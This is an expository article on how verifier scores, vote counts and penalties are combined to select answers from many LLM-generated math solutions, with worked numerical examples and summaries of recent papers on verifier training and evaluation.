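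Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the scores for each answer follow a normal distribution, then with enough solutions the highest score belongs to the answer whose scores vary most, whatever the averages are. Suppose correct solutions score 0.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and wrong ones score 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correct answer has the highest score in any sample of ordinary size, but the two are level at around 2,000 solutions per answer, and the wrong answer is ahead beyond that. Real scores often stop at 1, so the theorem is only an approximation, but it explains how a verifier that scores correct solutions much higher on average can still fail under Best-of-N.

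Best-of-N can also fail when the verifier's average error is low. A verifier that is completely wrong about 1% of the solver's solutions and exactly right about the rest has a mean squared error of 0.01. A sample of 20 solutions includes at least one of the misjudged ones 18% of the time, and a sample of 500 almost always does. Di and colleagues show that in the worst case, the loss from Best-of-N grows with the square root of N until it levels off.

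### Pessimistic Verification

In full, Shi and Jin's rule returns the answer with the highest value of

$$\bar r(a)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{\ln(NM)}{n(a)\,M+1},$$

where r̄(a) is the mean score of answer *a*, n(a)M is the number of verdicts behind it, NM is the number of verdicts on the whole problem, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty comes from Shi and Jin's treatment of answers as slot machines. A gambler with many rounds left has reason to try a machine with an uncertain payout, since it may turn out to be the best one, and many bandit algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty. A selector chooses once and cannot learn from the result, so it has more reason for caution. They therefore turn the bonus into a deduction, following the pessimism principle from reinforcement learning. The logarithm makes the deduction for a single answer grow slowly with sample size, which is appropriate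 because larger samples tend to contain more rare answers that might score well by luck.

At α = 0, the penalty disappears and the rule selects the answer with the highest mean score. As α grows without bound, the penalty outweighs every difference between the means, and the rule selects the answer with the largest group, as majority voting does. For a fixed α, raising M shifts the rule towards the mean score, because each answer gets more verdicts and its penalty shrinks.

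Suppose the verifier gives one verdict on each solution in the pool of 20, and approves three of the four correct solutions, four of the twelve with the frequent wrong answer, and one of the four single answers. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the penalties are 0.60α for the correct answer, 0.23α for the frequent wrong answer and 1.50α for the approved single answer.

| α | Correct answer | Frequent wrong answer | Approved single answer | Winner |
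|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.00 | single answer |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.85 | single answer |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.25 | correct answer |
| 1.5 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −1.25 | frequent wrong answer |

The correct answer scores higher than the single answer when 0.75 − 0.60α exceeds 1 − 1.50α, which happens when α is above about 0.28. It scores higher than the frequent wrong answer until α reaches about 1.13, so only values between these two select the correct answer.

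The range of α that works depends on which verdicts the verifier happens to give. If it approves all four correct solutions, any α from just above 0 to 1.81 works. If it approves only two, no α works, because the correct answer needs an α above 0.56 to outscore the single answer and below 0.45 to outscore the frequent answer.

The acceptance rates are known in this example, so the binomial distribution gives the chance that each rule picks the correct answer from the pool. The middle column shows this chance with one independent verdict per solution and ties broken at random. The right column shows its limit as the number of verdicts per solution grows.

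| Rule | One verdict per solution | Very many verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 0% |
| Mean score | 36% | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 42% | 100% |
| Summed score | 43% | 0% |
| Pessimistic Verification, α = 0.1 | 54% | 100% |
| Pessimistic Verification, α = 0.5 | 82% | 100% |
| Pessimistic Verification, α = 1 | 72% | 100% |

With a single verdict, the plain average does worse than the sum it was meant to improve on. Adding a moderate penalty more than doubles the average's success rate. The mean and Best-of-N look better in the right-hand column than they might in practice, because the example gives every wrong solution the same acceptance rate, while a real pool may contain a wrong solution that the verifier nearly always approves.

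### Choosing α

Shi and Jin set α to 0.1 and took up to 64 verdicts on each solution. Montgomery and colleagues used 0.5 with a discriminative verifier, for which M is in effect 1. They tried a range of values on a held-out set of problems, and accuracy peaked near 0.5 for samples of 4 to 32 solutions. They think the smaller value suits Shi and Jin's system because a stronger verifier and a larger M justify more trust in the scores. The example supports their point about M, because with one verdict per solution, an α of 0.1 is too small to stop the lucky single answer from winning.

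Neither number will necessarily suit another verifier, because the effect of α depends on how much the scores differ. If a verifier gives almost every solution between 0.9 and 1, the average scores of two answers can differ by at most about 0.1. In the pool of 20 with one score per solution, an α of 0.5 subtracts 0.18 more from a group of four than from a group of twelve, so the larger group would always win. A developer has to choose α on labelled problems, using the same solver, verifier, N and M as the final system.

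The penalty also does harm when the correct answer is rare. In the AIME sample, with four verdicts on each solution, the penalty for the lone correct answer, 601, is 0.79α larger than the penalty for the frequent wrong answer, 1. At α = 0.1, the mean score of 601 has to exceed that of 1 by at least 0.08, which a good verifier could achieve. At α = 0.5, the required lead is 0.39. When α is above 1.27, 601 cannot win even if the verifier approves it every time and rejects every solution whose answer is 1.

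The formula is a rough rule, not a statistical confidence limit. The random error of an average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of verdicts, but this penalty shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number itself. The formula also gives sixteen verdicts on one solution the same weight as one verdict on each of sixteen solutions. Verdicts on sixteen solutions are usually better evidence about the answer, because repeated verdicts on one solution all depend on how it presents the argument.

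### When adding up scores is the right thing to do

If the verifier is calibrated, meaning that solutions it scores 0.7 are correct 70% of the time, the sum of its scores for an answer estimates how often a correct solution ends in that answer. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) give the argument in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. Let P(y) be the probability that the solver writes solution y, and V(y) the probability that y is correct. Then P(y)V(y) is the probability that the solver writes y and y is correct. Dividing this by its total over all solutions gives the probability of y among correct solutions. Sampling from the solver already produces each solution in proportion to P(y), so it is enough to add up V(y) over the sampled solutions that share an answer.

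An answer's summed score estimates how many correct solutions end in that answer, which is different from the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose the system can't distinguish between 100 problems. On each problem, twelve solutions give the same answer, each with a calibrated score of 0.25. Four solutions give a second answer, each with a score of 0.6, and four more each give a different answer, with scores that add up to 0.15. The frequent answer is correct on 25 problems, which gives 300 correct solutions. The second answer is correct on 60 problems, which gives 240, and the single answers add 15. The frequent answer therefore accounts for 54% of all correct solutions, and its summed score is 3.0, compared with 2.4 for the second answer. Yet always returning the second answer would solve 60 problems, while always returning the frequent answer would solve 25.

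The sum goes wrong here because solutions with the same final answer are right or wrong together. Twelve scores of 0.25 are twelve estimates of one event, and adding them counts that event twelve times. If the scores are calibrated in this sense, the mean is the better guide to which answer is most probably correct. Summing makes more sense when the verifier judges each solution alone and the counts contain information that its scores lack. For example, if a solver's most common answer is usually right, frequency is evidence of correctness, and a rule that ignores it will get some problems wrong unnecessarily.

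Fadeeva and colleagues also raise the verifier's score to a power to control its influence while the solver is still writing. The same adjustment works on finished solutions. Squaring every score in the pool of 20 makes the correct answer win by 2.56 to 1.08. When the verifier accepts wrong solutions 55% of the time, squaring is not enough, but cubing makes the correct answer win narrowly, by 2.05 to 2.00. As the power increases, the highest score outweighs all the others and the rule turns into Best-of-N. Raising a verdict of 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it, so the selector must first average several verdicts on each solution.

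### Letting rejections count against an answer

Under a plain sum, a rejected solution adds nothing to its answer's total, but it takes nothing away either. Eight rejections of the frequent wrong answer in the example therefore cost it nothing. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive a weight for each solution that can be negative. For a solution with score s it is

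$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{correct})}{P(s\mid\text{wrong})}\;+\;\log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q},$$

where q is the probability that the solver's solution is correct and m is the number of different answers. The first term is positive if correct solutions receive the score s more often than wrong ones do, and negative otherwise. The second expresses how much the solver's own choice of answer is worth as evidence.

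In the pool of 20, q is 0.2 and m is 6, so an approval adds 1.20 to an answer's total and a rejection subtracts 1.03. With the same verdicts as before, the correct answer totals 2.6, the approved single answer 1.2 and the frequent wrong answer −3.4. Over all possible sets of verdicts, with one verdict per solution, this rule picks the correct answer 83% of the time, about as often as Pessimistic Verification with a well-chosen α.

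That result relies on knowing q. If a developer assumed the solver was right 80% of the time, even a rejected solution would add 1.7 to its answer's score, and the frequent wrong answer would win by 29.9 to 13.7. The derivation also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, which is false on problems where one wrong answer dominates. Kuang and colleagues estimate q for each new question from the verifier's scores, after calibrating those scores on problems with known answers.

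They also tested a simpler version that subtracts a constant b from every score before adding the scores up, so that solutions scoring below b count against their answer. For the hard variant of the example, with acceptance rates of 0.8 and 0.55, any b between 0.43 and 0.88 gives the correct answer the highest expected total. The best weights varied considerably between pairs of solver and verifier, but low scores consistently received negative weights. Their verifiers were process reward models, which grade a solution step by step. The calibrated weights matched plain weighted voting with roughly a fifth to a third of the computation.

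Another way to combine the two signals is to add them. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) rescales the mean scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, does the same with the frequencies, and adds the two with a weight of one half each. With the long-run scores in the example, the correct answer wins by 0.64 to 0.50. With the single-verdict results, it loses to the frequent wrong answer by 0.51 to 0.67, because the lucky single answer now has the highest mean and the correct answer's rescaled mean falls below 1.

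### Resampling and frequency thresholds

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, observe that Best-of-N often answers the same question correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. They ran it with 64 solutions per question on 500 mathematics questions. On about 175 of them, its chance of returning the correct answer was between 10% and 90%, so a fresh sample of solutions could easily have changed the outcome. In many such cases, the correct answer is still the one Best-of-N is most likely to return. Their method estimates the most likely answer by drawing thousands of small subsets of m solutions from the existing pool, with replacement, finding the highest-scoring solution in each, and returning the answer that wins most often. Since the scores already exist, this needs no further calls to either model.

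Suppose that in the pool of 20, one of the wrong answers that appear only once has the highest score, the four correct solutions come next, and the twelve frequent wrong ones rank below them. Best-of-N returns the top-scoring single answer. With subsets of four, that answer wins only in the 19% of subsets that include it, while the correct answer wins 50% and the frequent wrong answer 32%. Changing the subset size has much the same effect as changing α. With subsets of two, the frequent wrong answer wins most often, and with subsets of 14 or more, the top-scoring single answer does. Subsets as large as the pool are a particularly bad choice, because about 63% of them contain the highest-scoring solution, which wins whenever it is included. Rakhsha and colleagues choose the size automatically for each problem, and their method improved on Best-of-N in 25 of 30 comparisons.

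Best-of-Majority, the rule that Di and colleagues propose, discards every answer whose share of the solutions is below a threshold. In their experiments, it then returns the remaining answer with the highest mean score. Their reasoning is again pessimistic, since they argue that a verifier is more likely to be wrong about answers that the solver rarely gives. Above the threshold, a more frequent answer has no further advantage. In the pool of 20, a threshold of 10% removes the four answers that appear only once, and the rule chooses between the other two by mean score. Even with one verdict per solution, it then picks the correct answer 97% of the time.

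To choose the threshold well, the developer would need to know p(c), how common the correct answer is. The theoretical guarantee uses a threshold of three quarters of p(c), which is unknown for a new problem, and it requires more solutions as p(c) shrinks. When p(c) is 0.2, as in the pool, it requires about 500 solutions if the verifier's mean squared error is 0.01. For the AIME question, where p(c) is about 0.005, the same formula gives more than 30,000. In a sample of 20 solutions to that question, the correct answer, 601, appears once, as do the wrong answers 4 and 6, so any threshold that removes those two also removes 601.

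## Training or choosing the verifier

The mean score works only if the verifier tends to score the correct answer higher than the wrong ones, and most general-purpose models judge hard mathematics unreliably unless they are trained for it. Developers therefore train a verifier on solutions whose correctness they know, or test existing models and choose among them.

### Training Heimdall

Shi and Jin trained Heimdall by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. They took competition problems with known answers and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, write 16 solutions to each. A program labelled each solution 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. Heimdall then read the problem and the solution's final write-up, without the long reasoning text before it, and produced its own reasoning and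 a verdict.

Heimdall received a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 otherwise. Nobody had to write example critiques for it to imitate, because the reward depended only on the last digit of its response. Heimdall was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update to the weights small.

Shi and Jin removed every problem whose solutions were all correct or all wrong. On such problems, a verifier can earn the full reward by recognising whether the problem is easy or hard, without checking the solution for mistakes. This doesn't help with selection, because every solution to a problem gets the same verdict and all the answers end up with the same mean score. On a problem with eight correct and eight wrong solutions, giving them all the same verdict earns an average reward of zero, so a verifier has to tell the solutions apart to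 do better. A second version trained with the removed problems included was less accurate, and the gap widened as training went on.

Removing one-sided problems does not fully eliminate the shortcut. If 15 of the 16 solutions are correct, a verifier that accepts them all still earns an average of 0.875. Training on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions to each problem would remove the remaining incentive.

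Training raised Heimdall's accuracy at judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems from 62.5% to 94.5%. Accepting every solution would have scored about 67%, better than Heimdall's starting accuracy, since Montgomery and colleagues found that the same solver is right 67.0% of the time on these problems. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to do the same job without special training, scored 80.9%, and Heimdall overtook it in fewer than 20 training steps. Heimdall's responses grew longer as it improved. In Shi and Jin's printed examples, it checks the solution's steps in order and substitutes results back into the problem's conditions.

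The final version of Heimdall was chosen by its performance on AIME 2024, so its 94.5% accuracy there is likely to be slightly optimistic. The AIME 2025 problems were not used in that choice and are a fairer test. Their solutions also seem harder to verify, since o1-mini's accuracy dropped to 75.3% on them.

Although the labels cover only final answers, some of Heimdall's skill carried over to proofs. Shi and Jin changed the prompt to ask about each step and gave the model ten olympiad proofs, which human experts also graded. It accepted both valid proofs and rejected seven of the eight flawed ones, but ten proofs are too few to estimate an error rate.

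### A cheaper discriminative verifier

Montgomery and colleagues trained a much smaller, discriminative verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a scalar head that gives each solution one score. They began with 32,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and had each of ten models answer every problem once: DeepSeek-R1, its six smaller "distilled" versions, and three other reasoning models. Software graded the final answers. They dropped problems on which all ten responses were right or all were wrong, and trained on the remaining 11,420 groups of responses.

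The training compares every correct response in a group with every wrong one. If C is the set of correct responses, W the set of wrong ones and r the score, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j\in W}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[r^2],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A pair with equal scores contributes 0.69 to the first term. If the correct response scores 2 higher, the pair contributes 0.13, and if the wrong one scores 2 higher, it contributes 2.13. The second term keeps the scores close to zero. A group of seven correct and three wrong responses provides 21 pairs.

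This loss deals with the difficulty shortcut more thoroughly than Heimdall's reward does. Raising the scores of all responses to an easy problem by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged, so detecting that a problem is easy doesn't reduce the verifier's loss. A problem whose responses are all correct or all wrong has no pairs to compare, so it contributes nothing to training.

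The drawback is that the scores have no natural zero and are not probabilities. Adding 1 to every score on a problem does not change the ranking of the mean scores, but adds 12 to the sum for a group of twelve and only 4 for a group of four. A developer who wants to sum these scores should first calibrate them on labelled problems.

Both training methods depend on correct reference answers, and public collections contain many errors. Shi and Jin had Heimdall judge 8,192 computer-generated problem-solution pairs from NuminaMath eight times each, and it rejected nearly half of them with high confidence. They checked ten of the pairs it never approved, and it was right about all ten. Dropping one-sided problems probably helps here too, because when the reference answer is wrong, all ten responses will usually be marked wrong and the problem will be dropped.

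### What "separately trained" means

A verifier trained separately from the solver can still start from the same model. Shi and Jin write only that they ran PPO on "a reasoning model". Montgomery and colleagues identify it as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was also Shi and Jin's main solver and the source of their training solutions. If that is right, the solver and verifier began with identical weights and differ because the verifier was then trained on labelled solutions.

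The training labels supply information that the solver's votes lack. Heimdall lost reward during training each time it approved one of the solver's typical mistakes. But rewarding correct verdicts may do little for a skill that the base model lacks. Shi and Jin trace some of Heimdall's remaining failures to its base model's weakness in spatial reasoning. The solver has the same weakness, so Heimdall is least reliable on some of the problems where the solver most needs correction.

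Heimdall was about as accurate on solutions by two other models, scoring 90.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 89.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures show that its training was not specific to one solver's writing. They are weaker evidence that it catches those models' mistakes, because a strong solver is usually right, so a verifier that accepted everything would also score well. A developer needs separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions.

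### Random and systematic errors

A generative verifier makes a random error when it misjudges a solution on one run but would judge it correctly on most others. Its error is systematic when most runs misjudge the solution in the same way. Averaging more verdicts removes random errors but not systematic ones. A discriminative verifier gives a solution the same score every time, so all its errors are systematic.

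Shi and Jin measured both kinds of error in Heimdall by taking 64 verdicts on each of 64 solutions per problem. As they took the majority of more verdicts, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 94.5% to about 97.5% and levelled off, while on AIME 2025 it levelled off at about 96.0%. So a little over half of the errors on the 2024 problems were random, and the rest remained after 64 verdicts. These were not confined to hard problems. For example, Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions to a problem that the solver got right 67% of the time.

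Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, report a case where extra verdicts coincided with much worse judgements. They gave three open models worked solutions to linear equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Some solutions took the usual route, while others contained a valid but unnecessary step, such as doubling both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10. The models had to judge whether the final answer was correct, whether every step was valid, and where the first error occurred.

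GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the final answer correctly for 97.7% of the ordinary solutions and 76.30% of the unusual ones. A majority vote over seven of its verdicts was correct for 32.04% of the unusual ones. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting reinforces a mistaken rule when the model applies it consistently.

Voting alone can't explain a drop this large. Voting over seven independent verdicts raises the average error rate most when all the errors fall on solutions that each verdict gets wrong about 71% of the time. The majority then gets those solutions wrong about 89% of the time, so voting can multiply the average error rate by at most 1.25. That would take GPT-OSS from 23.7% errors to about 30%, but the measured rate was 68%. The single verdicts used deterministic decoding, while the seven were sampled at temperature 0.3. That change, or something else in the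 procedure, must account for most of the drop. The result is a good reason to test a verifier at the settings it will run with, but it is weak evidence of how much harm voting does.

Mazdarani and Toxtli then fine-tuned the models on 27,000 labelled solutions, most of them unusual. The table shows how accurately the models judged the final answers of unusual solutions.

| Verifier | Original, one verdict | Original, seven verdicts | Fine-tuned, one verdict | Fine-tuned, seven verdicts |
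|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.3% | 32.0% | 73.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.7% | 34.4% | 76.5% | 78.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 67.9% | 25.0% | 67.1% | 66.7% |

After fine-tuning, the vote no longer caused a collapse, and it helped Qwen3-14B slightly. The vote helped that model far more in locating the first error, raising its accuracy from 44.9% to 81.7%. Phi-4-Reasoning, however, had learned to approve almost every final answer, and the vote removed its few remaining rejections. It scored 66.7%, the same as a verifier that accepts everything, because two thirds of the test solutions had correct final answers.

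Training on explanations polished by Google's Gemini 3 Flash worked much better for Phi-4-Reasoning, which reached 96.4% with one verdict, but it lowered Qwen3-14B to 59.4%. Mazdarani and Toxtli ran each training method once and tested only linear equations, so small differences in these figures mean little. The large differences show that a training method that works for one verifier can make another much worse.

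They found that when the original models had to judge the steps, they rejected 76% to 85% of correct but unusual solutions, compared with 2% to 8% of correct ordinary ones. On a problem where most solutions make the same mistake, the rare correct solution may well be unusual. A verifier with this bias would give that solution a low score however many times it ran.

### Verifiers that share the solver's mistakes

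Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how the relationship between solver and verifier affects the result, using 37 open models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. Each verifier judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. Base models, trained only to predict text, counted as separate families from the versions given further training.

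They compare the pairs by verifier gain, defined as the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If the solver is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct solutions at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}-p.$$

In the pool of 20 from the previous section, p is 0.2, t is 0.8 and f is 0.3, so the precision is 0.4 and the gain is 20 percentage points. Lu and colleagues intend the measure for rejection sampling, in which the solver keeps writing solutions until the verifier accepts one. They ran this procedure with 144 pairs of models, and the actual improvements followed the predicted gains more closely with ten attempts than with three.

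Verifier gain can mislead if precision is calculated over a whole benchmark at once. Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 10% on the other half, for an average of 50%. A verifier that accepts everything on the easy half and nothing on the hard half has a precision of 90% and an apparent gain of 40 points, yet it can't help choose between two answers to the same problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid this by calculating the share of accepted solutions that are correct for each problem separately. If the verifier rejects every solution to a problem, they use the solver's ordinary accuracy on that problem. By their measure, this verifier has a gain of zero.

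Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking solutions from other model families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families. Reasoning training strengthened this pattern in both of the Qwen families they tested.

To measure similarity directly, they converted the solutions of 12 models into numerical vectors representing the text's content and compared the vectors for each pair of models. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. These correlations do not prove that similarity itself causes the bad verdicts, because models with similar solutions may also have similar strengths.

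A verifier may favor the common wrong answer because it makes the same mistake as the solver. In examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared their result with the solution under review. A verifier that makes the solver's mistake will therefore approve the common wrong answer and reject the correct one. Then the wrong answer's score, v(w), is higher than the correct answer's, v(c), and both the mean and the sum choose the wrong answer.

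Lu and colleagues suggest a second reason, which is that reasoning models already check their work as they solve, so the errors left in their solutions are ones their own checks tend to miss. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Some of these failures are hard to attribute to a lack of information. In one transcript from Agrawal and colleagues, a model checking its own work quotes the condition that Sara earns $4 per lawn only after the first four, then approves an equation in which she is paid for every lawn.

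A model that often accepts its own errors may be lenient with all answers, or its errors may be unusually convincing to any verifier. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tests models on medical questions about images, describes a way to account for both possibilities. It considers only answers known to be wrong and hides which model wrote them. A statistical model then adjusts for each verifier's general leniency and each solver's general persuasiveness, and estimates how much the odds of acceptance change when the verifier wrote the answer. Even a clear effect could come from a shared writing style rather than from the verifier missing the same errors it makes as a solver.

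The verifier's test set should include the solver's own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a verifier can be excellent at spotting random or artificial errors and still miss the ones its solver tends to make.

### Difficult problems and strong solvers

Zhou and colleagues studied what else makes verification hard, using 14 open models and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as both solvers and verifiers. Their tests included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

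Verifiers accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no consistent trend. Their habit of solving the problem first would explain this, because a verifier's own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, which makes a correct solution look mistaken. This is bad for selection because correct answers are also rarer on hard problems.

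The solver's strength mainly affected how well verifiers caught errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared solvers only on problems where every solver had made an error, so the difference can't be explained by strong solvers failing only on the hardest problems. Qwen2.5-72B may have caught unusually few of Qwen3-32B's errors because the two models are related, but nearly all the verifiers had more trouble with stronger solvers. In the examples, weak solvers often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

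These rates limit how large a wrong majority the summed score can correct. A verifier that rejects 17% of wrong solutions accepts 83% of them. Even if it accepted every correct solution, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.83, or about 1.2, so the sum would fail whenever the wrong answer was more than 1.2 times as common as the correct one. For Llama's errors, the same calculation gives a ratio of up to 3.1. These figures are averages over many problems and can be higher or lower on individual ones. A verifier that worked well with one solver may therefore add little after the solver is upgraded, so the developer has to measure it again.

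A stronger verifier does not always solve the problem. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions. On hard problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the acceptance rate for correct solutions and the rejection rate for wrong ones) levelled off at around 65%. GPT-4o's advantage as a verifier over the small Qwen2.5-7B also shrank when the solver was strong. These models are old by current standards, so the figures will have changed, but it is still worth comparing a small verifier with a larger one before paying for the larger one.

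### Averaging several verifiers

Repeated runs of one verifier leave its systematic errors in place, so it is natural to use several different verifiers. Suppose five verifiers each accept correct solutions 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. A single verdict ranks a correct solution above a wrong one 85% of the time, with ties broken at random. Counting approvals from all five raises this to 99.5%. But if four of the five are no better than a coin toss, counting all approvals equally gives the right ranking only 67% of the time, and the developer would do better to use the one good verifier alone.

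Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, give every verifier equal weight. They built 20 verifiers from two inexpensive models, Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, by varying the instructions. Some verifiers checked arithmetic and others checked logic or units. Some gave an immediate verdict, while others worked step by step. The system returns the solution with the most approvals. In one example, the verifier that checks units approves a wrong solution because the problem contains no units, but three of the other four catch the mistake.

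A verifier that approves everything is harmless in such a count, because it adds one point to every solution. If the system then requires a majority of approvals, this verifier does harm by making the threshold easier to reach for both right and wrong solutions. A verifier with erratic verdicts does harm in both cases.

Lifshitz and colleagues used separate validation questions to choose a subset of verifiers for each subject. On two benchmarks with four solvers each, the chosen subset beat the full set in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other, mostly by one or two points. They also compared the subset with repeated runs of its best member, using the same number of verdicts. The subset won seven of these eight comparisons. The exception was Gemini-1.5-Pro on GPQA, where repeating the best verifier scored 55% and the subset scored 49%. The GPQA test had only 100 questions, so each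 percentage point there represents one question.

Equal weights did worse with a more varied set of verifiers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) used 33 discriminative and generative verifiers to choose among 100 solutions by Llama 3.3 70B. The success rates of individual verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points. Averaging the scores of ten top-ranked verifiers from a public leaderboard gave 69.1% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for a plain majority vote. Their weighted system, Weaver, reached 87.7%.

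Weaver estimates how good each verifier is mostly from how the verifiers agree with one another. Let π be the share of solutions that are correct, which it estimates from five to ten labelled problems, and let verifier i accept correct solutions at rate aᵢ and wrong ones at rate bᵢ. If verifiers i and j make independent errors, the covariance of their verdicts, a measure of how far they agree beyond chance, is

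$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(a_i-b_i)(a_j-b_j).$$

Two verifiers that can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones will often agree, while one that guesses will agree with the others only as often as chance predicts. With at least three informative verifiers, these equations determine the size of each difference aᵢ − bᵢ. They do not determine its sign, because verifiers that were all reliably wrong would agree just as often, so most of the verifiers must be better than chance. As in Kuang and colleagues' method, an approval then adds log(aᵢ/bᵢ) to a solution's score, and a rejection usually lowers it.

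Before estimating the weights, Weaver converts all scores to 0 or 1 and discards verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything. Dropping these verifiers raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2% in one comparison. Most of the improvement came from GPQA, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by less than half a percentage point.

Low recall, meaning that a verifier rejects most correct solutions, causes a different problem. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 50 small checking programs for each of 26 design tasks, such as arranging a bedroom or a poster. An equally weighted majority vote of the programs was the best of four methods, or tied for best, on eight tasks. But it was the worst or second worst on the four tasks where the average program accepted fewer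 than a third of the good designs. If five independent programs each accept a good design 30% of the time, a majority accepts it only 16% of the time, and adding more such programs lowers that further.

Low recall does less harm to a selector that compares mean scores, because such a selector needs no pass mark. Weaver gave the best average results in the layout tests too, but only after the team added a stricter filter that used about ten labelled designs per task.

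On wrong-majority problems, the weak point of any such method is its assumption that verifiers err independently. Two verifiers that make the same mistakes agree more often than their accuracy justifies, so Weaver overestimates their accuracy and gives both too much weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the benefit of adding verifiers tapered off, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard examples. If the verifiers also tend to accept the solver's most common wrong answer, adding more of them will only make that answer's approval more consistent.

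## Deciding when the verifier may overrule the vote

Choosing by mean score ignores vote counts, which are useful evidence whenever a solver's more frequent answers are more often correct. On part of GSM8K, with four solutions per problem, Agrawal and colleagues found that answers with one vote were correct 9.7% of the time, answers with two votes 51.1%, and answers with three votes 77.8%. Comparing mean scores alone amounts to assuming that all three are equally likely to be correct before the verifier scores them.

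Always following the vote makes the verifier useless, so the developer needs to know how much evidence from the verifier outweighs a given lead in votes. The developer can calculate this with Bayes' rule.

### How strong the evidence must be

The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a solution is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. A probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3. If a verifier accepts correct solutions at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by the likelihood ratio, t/f. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a short proof, which assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of the solver's once we know whether the solution is correct.

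Agrawal and colleagues derive a condition for overruling the vote from this. After the verifier approves a less frequent answer, the challenger, its odds must exceed those of the majority answer. That requires

$$\frac{t}{f} \;>\; \frac{\text{odds that the majority answer is correct}}{\text{odds that the challenger is correct}}.$$

On GSM8K, the odds that an answer is correct are about 3.5 if it has three votes and 0.11 if it has one. Overturning a 3–1 split therefore takes a likelihood ratio above about 32. When the votes split 2–1–1, a one-vote challenger needs a ratio of 9.7. In a 2–2 tie, any ratio above 1 is enough, so even a slightly informative verifier can break the tie.

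The condition is stricter than accuracy alone requires, because it raises the challenger's odds without lowering those of the majority answer. Two different answers can't both be correct, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. Suppose that in 1,000 problems with a 3–1 split, the majority answer is correct on 778 and the challenger on 97. A verifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0.05 has a ratio of only 16. It approves the challenger on about 78 of the 97 problems where the challenger is correct, and on about 39 of the 778 where the majority answer is correct. Overruling the vote after every approval would therefore fix about 78 answers and break about 39, a net gain of about 39 correct answers.

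Fixes outnumber breaks whenever t/f exceeds the probability that the majority answer is correct divided by the probability that the challenger is.

| Votes | Ratio needed under Agrawal and colleagues' condition | Ratio at which fixes equal breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 3–1 | about 32 | 8.0 |
| 2–1–1 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| 2–2 | 1 | 1 |

For a 3–1 split, the stricter condition gives each break the same weight as four fixes. That may suit a system whose users already rely on the majority answer.

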